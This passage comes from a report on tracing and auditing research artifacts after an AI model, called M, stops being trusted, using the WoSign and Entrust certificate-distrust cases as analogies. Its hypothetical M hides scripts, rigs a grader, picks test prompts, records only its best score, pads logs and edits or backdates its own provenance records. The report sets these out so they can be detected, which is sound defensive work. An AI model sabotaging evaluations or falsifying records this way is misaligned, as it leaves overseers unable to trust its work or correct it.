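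Here *v* is how much the probability of the bad result falls when investigators remove those agents' contributions. With the two copies, *v* is 1 when both are removed and 0 when only one is, so ρ is 1. A ρ near 1 means no single agent was decisive. The measure is still uncalibrated, and systems with harmless backups can also score high. For research lineage, removing in one step everything that came from M is probably enough.

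Ideas from a conversation are even harder to trace. Suppose M mentions to Ana a way to prove the bound in record 7, and a week later she writes the proof herself. No file has passed between them, and nobody can test whether she would have found the proof without the conversation. The project could ask her where the idea came from, but she may not remember.

Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this with 184 people. Each participant wrote 20 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and copied another 20 from a chatbot. They then wrote a sentence about each idea, using the chatbot for half of the sentences. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with each idea alone or with AI support.

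| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Average confidence (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 78.9 |

When people had written up the chatbot's idea in their own words, they did worse than chance at identifying whose idea it was. They usually claimed it as their own, and in this group higher confidence went with slightly lower accuracy. People also often credited the chatbot with their own ideas when it had written them up.

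Ana might remember a long research discussion better than a three-word idea she had copied among many others. But her situation closely resembles the worst row of the table, so her statement that record 7 had no AI input would be weak evidence even if she were honest.

If everything Ana did after talking to M counted as derived from M, most of her work would soon carry that label. It would be more useful to record conversations separately, for example as "informed by", with a link to the chat. Investigators could then check the idea itself. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it, so record 7 would need little more than a careful check of the proof. If M had instead suggested which studies to leave out of the survey in record 4, someone would have to reconsider that choice.

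### Refusing work that has no record

A project can refuse to use any artifact without a valid record. An unrecorded filter.py could still be in the repository, but the evaluation system would not run it. M would therefore have a reason to record its scripts.

The internet standard *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, March 2026) describes a log that checks each signed statement against a registration policy before accepting it. The policy can use information attached to the statement, such as who signed it, but the log doesn't read the statement itself, which may be encrypted. The policy could require that filter.py's record come from the project's own recorder, but the check couldn't detect a false maker or a missing input. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised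 Issuers, but it holds them accountable", though accountability probably works better on a company that could lose customers than on M.

M could also benefit from filter.py without submitting it. Suppose the script removes test prompts that a certain model fails. M could run it in its own container and submit only the remaining prompts as record 6, and both the dataset and its record would be valid. The project could make this harder by building the final dataset on a clean machine that contains only admitted files. But M could still favour that model without a script, by choosing different prompts from the start.

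Gates also can't detect discarded results. If M runs an evaluation five times and records only the best score, the gate receives one result with a valid record. If M could run the evaluation only through a queue that issues a number before each run, four numbers would have no results, and M would have to explain them.

### Comparing independent counts

Another way to find missing records is to compare two counts of the same activity. Zhao borrows this from financial auditing, where auditors check that recorded events happened and, separately, that the company recorded every event. For M, the serving platform could count the tokens it generated, which are the short pieces of text that models write in. The project could compare this with the text in its log:

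```
Session 12                          replies   tokens
generated by the serving platform        41   48,200
stored in the project's log              40   46,900
missing                                   1    1,300
```

The missing reply is long enough to contain a script of about a hundred lines, so it could be where filter.py came from. M could hide the difference between the totals by adding 1,300 tokens of filler to the log, so comparing digests of the individual replies is safer. But if M had written a ten-line program that generated filter.py, the platform would have counted only those ten lines, and the two counts could match. They would also match if M had written the script through an account that neither count covered.

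A difference doesn't prove misconduct either. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records of agent runs with a log kept outside the agents' software, and found 33 that would have misled a reader. Nearly all came from SWE-agent, which discards some replies by design. Before using counts to investigate M, a project should find out how large such differences usually are. Otherwise it might blame M for an ordinary software fault, or dismiss a real omission as a fault.

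Processor time can provide a second way to count evaluations. If the cluster's scheduler lists five similar jobs but the log has only one result, someone should ask about the other four. They may have crashed, or M may have discarded their scores.

### Searching M's past output

If the serving platform has stored everything M wrote, investigators can search it for text that resembles filter.py. The search doesn't depend on Ana's memory, and it could find M's original even if she had retyped it or renamed the variables.

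In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this on ordinary prose. They had a second model paraphrase AI-written passages, then searched by meaning for the originals in a database of 15 million stored outputs. The search detected 97.3% of paraphrases of passages based on one collection of books and 80.4% of those based on Wikipedia, while wrongly matching 1% of human texts. In one test with the same false-alarm rate, paraphrasing reduced the detection rate of DetectGPT, which looks for statistical signs of AI writing, from 70.3% to 4.6%.

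These results are three years old and come from much weaker models. The rates could be quite different for code, or for a model that rewrites its work to evade the search.

Even a 1% false-positive rate can create a lot of work. If a project has 10,000 human-made files and 100 that people copied from M, a search that detects 80% of copies would find 80 of them and wrongly flag 100 human-made files. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but miss more copies.

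Investigators also have to check which way the copying went. If Ana had written filter.py and asked M to fix a typo, M's reply might repeat the whole script, and the search would find a near-perfect match. The prompt would show that Ana's version came first, so the platform has to store prompts as well as replies.

Finding no match in the log reveals much less than finding one. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that a search may fail because a paraphrase changed the text's meaning or because the search missed the paraphrase. An idea from a chat could easily escape detection, because two sentences of advice and the ten-page proof they inspired have little text in common. The survey also raises privacy concerns about storing every output.

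### When honest answers are expensive

Strict rules may give people a reason to misreport AI use. Suppose the gate holds any file with AI input for a two-day review. If Ana used one suggestion from M in a fifty-line script, she may be tempted to write "None" under inputs. Her signature would then make a false statement look more reliable. If false declarations instead carry a penalty, the safest answer is to mark everything as AI-derived. In the invented log, investigators would then have to recheck all ten artifacts instead of the four that an accurate log would have identified.

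It is hard to predict how often this would happen, but Zindulka and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with penalties, because a project that punished every wrong declaration would punish many people for ordinary forgetting.

The project can reduce the problem by asking people for less information. The serving platform and repository should fill in whatever they can detect, so that Ana only has to answer questions about what they can't, such as advice from a web chat. She should answer when she submits the file, not weeks later, and should be able to choose "not sure". A truthful "yes" shouldn't delay her work, so the project can store the answer and use it only if it later stops trusting M.

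"Not sure" could become the answer that everyone picks to save time. To check for this, someone could compare the declarations for twenty randomly chosen files each month with the makers' chats, if the makers consent. Any files in the sample that had no declaration, like filter.py, would also show that the project's gate can let undeclared files through.

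## How are the records used once trust is withdrawn?

When investigators stop trusting M, they need to know which records existed before M could interfere with them. They can't rely on M's own dates, so they need dates from someone else. Browser makers have had the same problem with certificate authorities, which issue certificates for websites.

### WoSign's false dates

From 1 January 2016, industry rules banned certificate authorities from signing new certificates with SHA-1. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date inside each certificate. The authority chooses this date, so it could sign a certificate in January 2016 and date it December 2015.

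*WoSign and StartCom*, a report by Firefox's developer Mozilla, describes 62 SHA-1 certificates from the Chinese certificate authority WoSign with a start date of Sunday, 20 December 2015. WoSign normally issued such certificates during office hours on working days, with a dip at lunchtime, but the times on these 62 covered all 24 hours. Mozilla concluded that WoSign had probably made them in 2016, or in a few cases on 31 December 2015, and backdated them.

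Six of the 62 also contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs. To get one, an authority sends a log the nearly finished certificate. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, and the authority adds it before signing the final version. WoSign therefore can't have signed any of the six before the log's timestamp. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists the dates, including these:

```
Certificate for my.xbniao.com
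  start date chosen by WoSign    20 December 2015
  timestamp from the log         18 January 2016
```

The gap was 10 to 28 days in the six certificates, and never more than 51 hours in WoSign's other 892 certificates of the same kind. Mozilla had only circumstantial evidence for most of the remaining 56. According to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), the company denied the backdating until there was enough data to prove it.

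Mozilla then stopped trusting new certificates from WoSign, but it still used the start date to decide which ones were new, rejecting any dated after 21 October 2016. WoSign could have backdated new certificates too, so Mozilla threatened to remove all trust, immediately and permanently, if it found more backdating. That threat might deter a company, but it probably wouldn't deter M.

Google Chrome was stricter about older certificates. It accepted them only if they met its Certificate Transparency policy or belonged to a limited set of known customers (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). Whalley warned that some customers' existing certificates might stop working as a result.

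### Entrust and the logs' clocks

By 2024, Chrome could use the logs' dates for the cutoff. In *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another authority, after six years of compliance failures. Google originally set the cutoff for 31 October 2024 and later moved it to 11 November.

The rule appears in the source code of Chromium (2021), the open-source project behind Chrome. A certificate must have at least one valid log timestamp that is not after the cutoff. Two invented certificates show the effect:

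| Start date chosen by Entrust | Earliest log timestamp | Chrome's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2024 | 1 November 2024 | Accept |
| 1 November 2024 | 20 November 2024 | Reject |

Backdating the second certificate would have gained Entrust nothing, because an honest log would not have signed an earlier timestamp. *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) acknowledges that a log could sign a false timestamp, though there is no evidence that one ever has. If one did, Chrome could require all of a certificate's timestamps to meet the cutoff, and several logs would then have to collude. Google applied the earliest-timestamp rule again in 2025, to the certificate authorities Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock.

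Google set Entrust's cutoff more than four months ahead, which gave websites time to switch. If a key is stolen, *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* recommends setting the cutoff just before the theft, so that older certificates keep working and any that the thief made do not. Investigators would also need a cutoff in the past for M.

Chromium's developers have since added a cutoff based on a certificate's position in a log rather than its date. Mueller (2026), in *Add Chrome Root Store index-based constraints for Merkle Tree Certs*, describes it as similar to the timestamp rule. It applies to a new kind of certificate that browsers check against a Merkle tree. Chrome could, for example, reject every certificate after number 5,000. A research project can likewise reject every record after a chosen checkpoint in its log.

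### Why research is harder to cut off

Old website certificates soon expire. When Google acted against Entrust, a certificate could last at most 398 days. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, the limit has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. Websites can also replace a certificate with an equivalent one from another authority.

Research results don't expire, so people might still use M's test prompts in five years, and anything they make with them could inherit a flaw. A flaw in a website's certificate doesn't spread this way, because nobody uses one website's certificate to make another's.

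Investigators also learn less from the date of M's work than from the date of a certificate. Google was willing to let Entrust's older certificates expire normally, so Chrome only had to check which ones were old. An outside date on record 3 would show that M's grader existed before M could alter the log, but M could have rigged the grader while writing it. Investigators therefore use the cutoff to decide which records to rely on, but they still have to trace all of M's work, whatever its date.

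### The tracing procedure

The procedure sorts every artifact into one of three classes:

```
cutoff     = earliest moment when M may have acted against the project
checkpoint = newest one that the witnesses signed before the cutoff
n          = size of the checkpoint

if the log's first n records do not produce the checkpoint's root:
    keep all the evidence and go back to the previous checkpoint

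for each record, in log order:
    if the maker is M, or any input is "from M":
        class = "from M"
    else if the record's number is at most n
            and every input is "independent":
        class = "independent"
    else:
        class = "undetermined"

for each file that matches no record's digest:
    class = "undetermined"
```

Investigators should get the checkpoints directly from the outside parties, since M could supply false ones. If they have all the records, they can compute the old roots themselves and don't need a consistency proof from the log's server. They should also compute the digest of every file in the repository. If someone had changed the plotting tool after record 2, its digest would no longer match the one in that record.

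An artifact's inputs normally come before it in the log, so investigators can find everything derived from the distrusted model's work in a single pass from start to finish, however long the chains are. If some records list later entries as inputs, investigators can repeat the pass until no artifact's classification changes.

Investigators can use an unverified record as grounds to suspect an artifact, but not to clear it. The distrusted model has an obvious reason to write "Human" or "None" in a record it controls, and much less reason to link an artifact to its own work. It might occasionally add a false link to waste investigators' time or discredit a colleague's result, but investigators would discover this when they rechecked the artifact.

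### Running it on the ten records

Investigators set the cutoff at the moment M received its logging credentials. The outside parties had countersigned the log at size 7 just before that, so *n* is 7. The first seven records produce root7, and the procedure then gives:

| Artifact | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Honesty questions | Independent | Human work, no inputs |
| 2. Plotting tool | Independent | Human work, no inputs |
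| 3. Grader | From M | M made it |
| 4. Survey | Independent | Human work, no inputs |
| 5. Faster grader | From M | Built from 3 |
| 6. Test prompts | From M | M made them |
| 7. Proof | Independent | Human work, no inputs |
| 8. Evaluation result | From M | Used 5 and 6 |
| 9. Backup script | Undetermined | No countersigned checkpoint covers its record |
| 10. French translation | Undetermined | No countersigned checkpoint covers its record |
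| filter.py | Undetermined | It has no record |

The classification of the four artifacts as independent is only as reliable as the recorder. The checkpoint shows that nobody has changed records 1, 2, 4 and 7 since the outside parties signed, but it can't show that the recorder knew about every input. If whoever wrote the proof got the idea from M and the project counts that as derivation, record 7 belongs in another class.

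An "undetermined" artifact may not be M's work. The French translation, for example, may well be honest human work, since its only listed input is independent. But M could have written that record, so investigators need other evidence. They could check the serving platform's logs for a request to translate the questions, or ask a French speaker to compare the two versions. Chrome made a similar choice in 2016, when it rejected some of WoSign's older certificates because it couldn't safely trust them all.

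### If M had access earlier

Suppose investigators discover that M had been using a researcher's account since just after record 3. They move the cutoff back to before record 4, and the newest countersigned checkpoint before it is now the one for size 3. The classes would be the same if the cutoff stayed after record 7 but no witness had signed the checkpoint for size 7:

| Class | Original case | Cutoff before record 4, or no witness at size 7 |
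|---|---|---|
| From M | 3, 5, 6, 8 | 3, 5, 6, 8 |
| Independent | 1, 2, 4, 7 | 1, 2 |
| Undetermined | 9, 10, filter.py | 4, 7, 9, 10, filter.py |

The survey and the proof become undetermined either way, but investigators would need different evidence to clear them.

With the earlier cutoff, the countersigned checkpoint for size 7 still shows that nobody has changed records 4 to 7 since the outside parties signed them, but they may have been false when M wrote them. Another copy of the log would contain the same records, so investigators would need a separate source, such as the serving platform's record of what M wrote.

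If the checkpoint for size 7 had no witness, M may have changed records that the recorder had written correctly. An old copy of the log on a disk that M could never reach would then be enough to clear records 4 and 7 of suspicion. Intact check values would also be enough if the recorder destroys each signing key after use, because those keys were gone before M arrived.

Without a witness, M could also have edited its own records. If it had changed the maker in record 6 to "Human" and the input in record 5 to "None", the procedure would put records 5, 6 and 8 in the undetermined class, along with everything else after record 3. Eight artifacts would need checking, but none of M's work would count as independent. If investigators had used only two classes and accepted every record that listed no link to M, they would have cleared the rigged evaluation.

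### Choosing the cutoff

Investigators rarely know when a model began to act against them. The date they caught it is usually too late a starting point, because the model may have misbehaved for months before then. It is safer to use the earliest date the model could have written to the log, including through a person's account or a stolen key.

METR had less confidence in OpenAI's transcripts from after 13 July 2026, so anyone relying on them has to decide how much doubt they can accept.

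A cutoff that is too late can clear false records, while one that is too early creates extra work. Investigators can run the procedure with several cutoffs and see which artifacts change class. In the invented project, only the survey and the proof change class. Two people could probably recheck both within a few weeks, so the earlier date would make sense. If the earlier date added 10,000 artifacts, investigators might recheck only those behind important decisions and label the others as uncertain.

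More frequent checkpoints make this choice cheaper, because investigators lose fewer good records from just before the cutoff.

### Discard or check again?

The procedure gives investigators a list of work to examine. They still have to decide what to do with each item, and the best choice depends on how hard the item is to check compared with how hard it is to redo.

A proof is often the easiest work to keep, because people can check it without knowing who wrote it. The test prompts in record 6 are much harder to clear, because each one could look reasonable even if M had chosen the set to favour a certain model. Discarding them and having people write new ones from the project's specification would probably be better.

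The grader falls somewhere in between. Investigators could mark a random sample of answers by hand and compare the results. If M had rigged the grader to misjudge 1% of answers, the chance that 200 random answers include none of them is:

```
0.99^200 = 0.13, or about 13%
```

With 500 answers, it falls below 1%. But M could have made the grader fail only on answers that contain a certain phrase, and the sample might include none of them. So someone should also read the grader's code, though if it is short, writing a new grader may be quicker.

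Investigators should work from the oldest artifacts forward, because if they reran the evaluation in record 8 before replacing the prompts, they would have to run it again afterwards. Once they have new prompts and a new grader, they can swap them in one at a time. If the score changes only with the new prompts, the problem was probably in the old prompts.

The project also has to tell everyone who has a copy of the four artifacts from M. Ayer points out in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* that many programs besides Firefox use Mozilla's list of trusted authorities, so a decision meant for one browser can affect many others. Research artifacts spread in a similar way, and another laboratory may have downloaded the grader in May. The project can publish the artifacts' digests so other teams can search their own files for matches. Digests won't match edited copies,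 so the list should also describe what each artifact does.

### How far should suspicion spread?

If people use each artifact to make three new ones, a single script by M will have 363 descendants after five steps. A small tool that M wrote early in a project could put nearly everything on the list. Investigators then need to decide which descendants to check first.

Asking how a flaw could have passed along each link is more useful than counting the steps from M. The evaluation result is two steps from M's grader, yet a rigged grader could make it worthless. If M had written the plotting tool, a report would be one step from it, but the damage might be limited to a few misleading charts. Investigators can also stop following a chain at an artifact they have checked thoroughly by other means, such as a proof, unless later work also used something else from M.

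Mozilla had to decide whether its distrust of WoSign should extend to StartCom, an Israeli authority that WoSign had bought without disclosing it. WoSign claimed that they still operated independently. But after StartCom closed for a system upgrade in December 2015, the serial numbers on its certificates followed the same odd pattern as WoSign's. They were 128 bits long, and the first hexadecimal digit was always between 1 and 6. Mozilla also found two StartCom certificates dated 20 December 2015 for Tyro, an Australian payment company. One of them first appeared in a public log in June 2016, the day after Tyro's previous SHA-1 certificate expired. Mozilla concluded that the two authorities shared owners, infrastructure and management, and acted against both.

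Developers would face a similar decision about models related to M. If Anthropic stopped trusting Claude Sonnet 5, for example, the tracing procedure would treat the early version of Opus 4.8 that learned from its training data as an artifact made from distrusted data. Developers would still have to make the much larger decision of whether to distrust everything that early version made, because the procedure checks only an artifact's listed inputs and whether M made it. They might first test whether the data had changed that version's behaviour, though those tests could miss a hidden change.

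### What to keep when the log doesn't match

Suppose the first seven records do not produce root7. Investigators can still use the checkpoint for size 3 if the first three records match it. They should cut off M's access and copy the log before anyone tries to repair it. Restoring a clean backup over the damaged log first would recover good records but erase the evidence of what had changed.

They should also keep:

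- The checkpoints, countersignatures and public keys
- Every older copy of the log, including ones on staff laptops
- The disks of the log server and the recorder, with the versions of the software they ran
- The serving platform's stored prompts and replies
- M's weights and settings, so that investigators can run it again in isolation

Once an older copy has shown which entry changed, the kind of change may suggest the cause. A single flipped bit in a file's digest would point to a hardware fault, as in DigiCert's Yeti log, while a change in the recorded maker from "M" to "Human" would point to tampering.

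Details that nobody expected to need can become important. Mozilla's case against WoSign relied partly on serial numbers, expiry times and the hours when staff worked. Similar patterns might expose false records written by the distrusted model, but a capable model could imitate normal patterns.

WoSign's own records were less useful. For several months in 2015, its system let applicants prove control of a website through any network port, including ports that ordinary users of a shared server could open. WoSign later produced a list of 72 affected certificates. Someone then reported that his certificate was missing from the list. WoSign's chief executive acknowledged that the system hadn't directly recorded the port, so he couldn't guarantee that the list was complete. A research project would have the same difficulty if its records named M but not its version, and only one version turned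 out to be dangerous.
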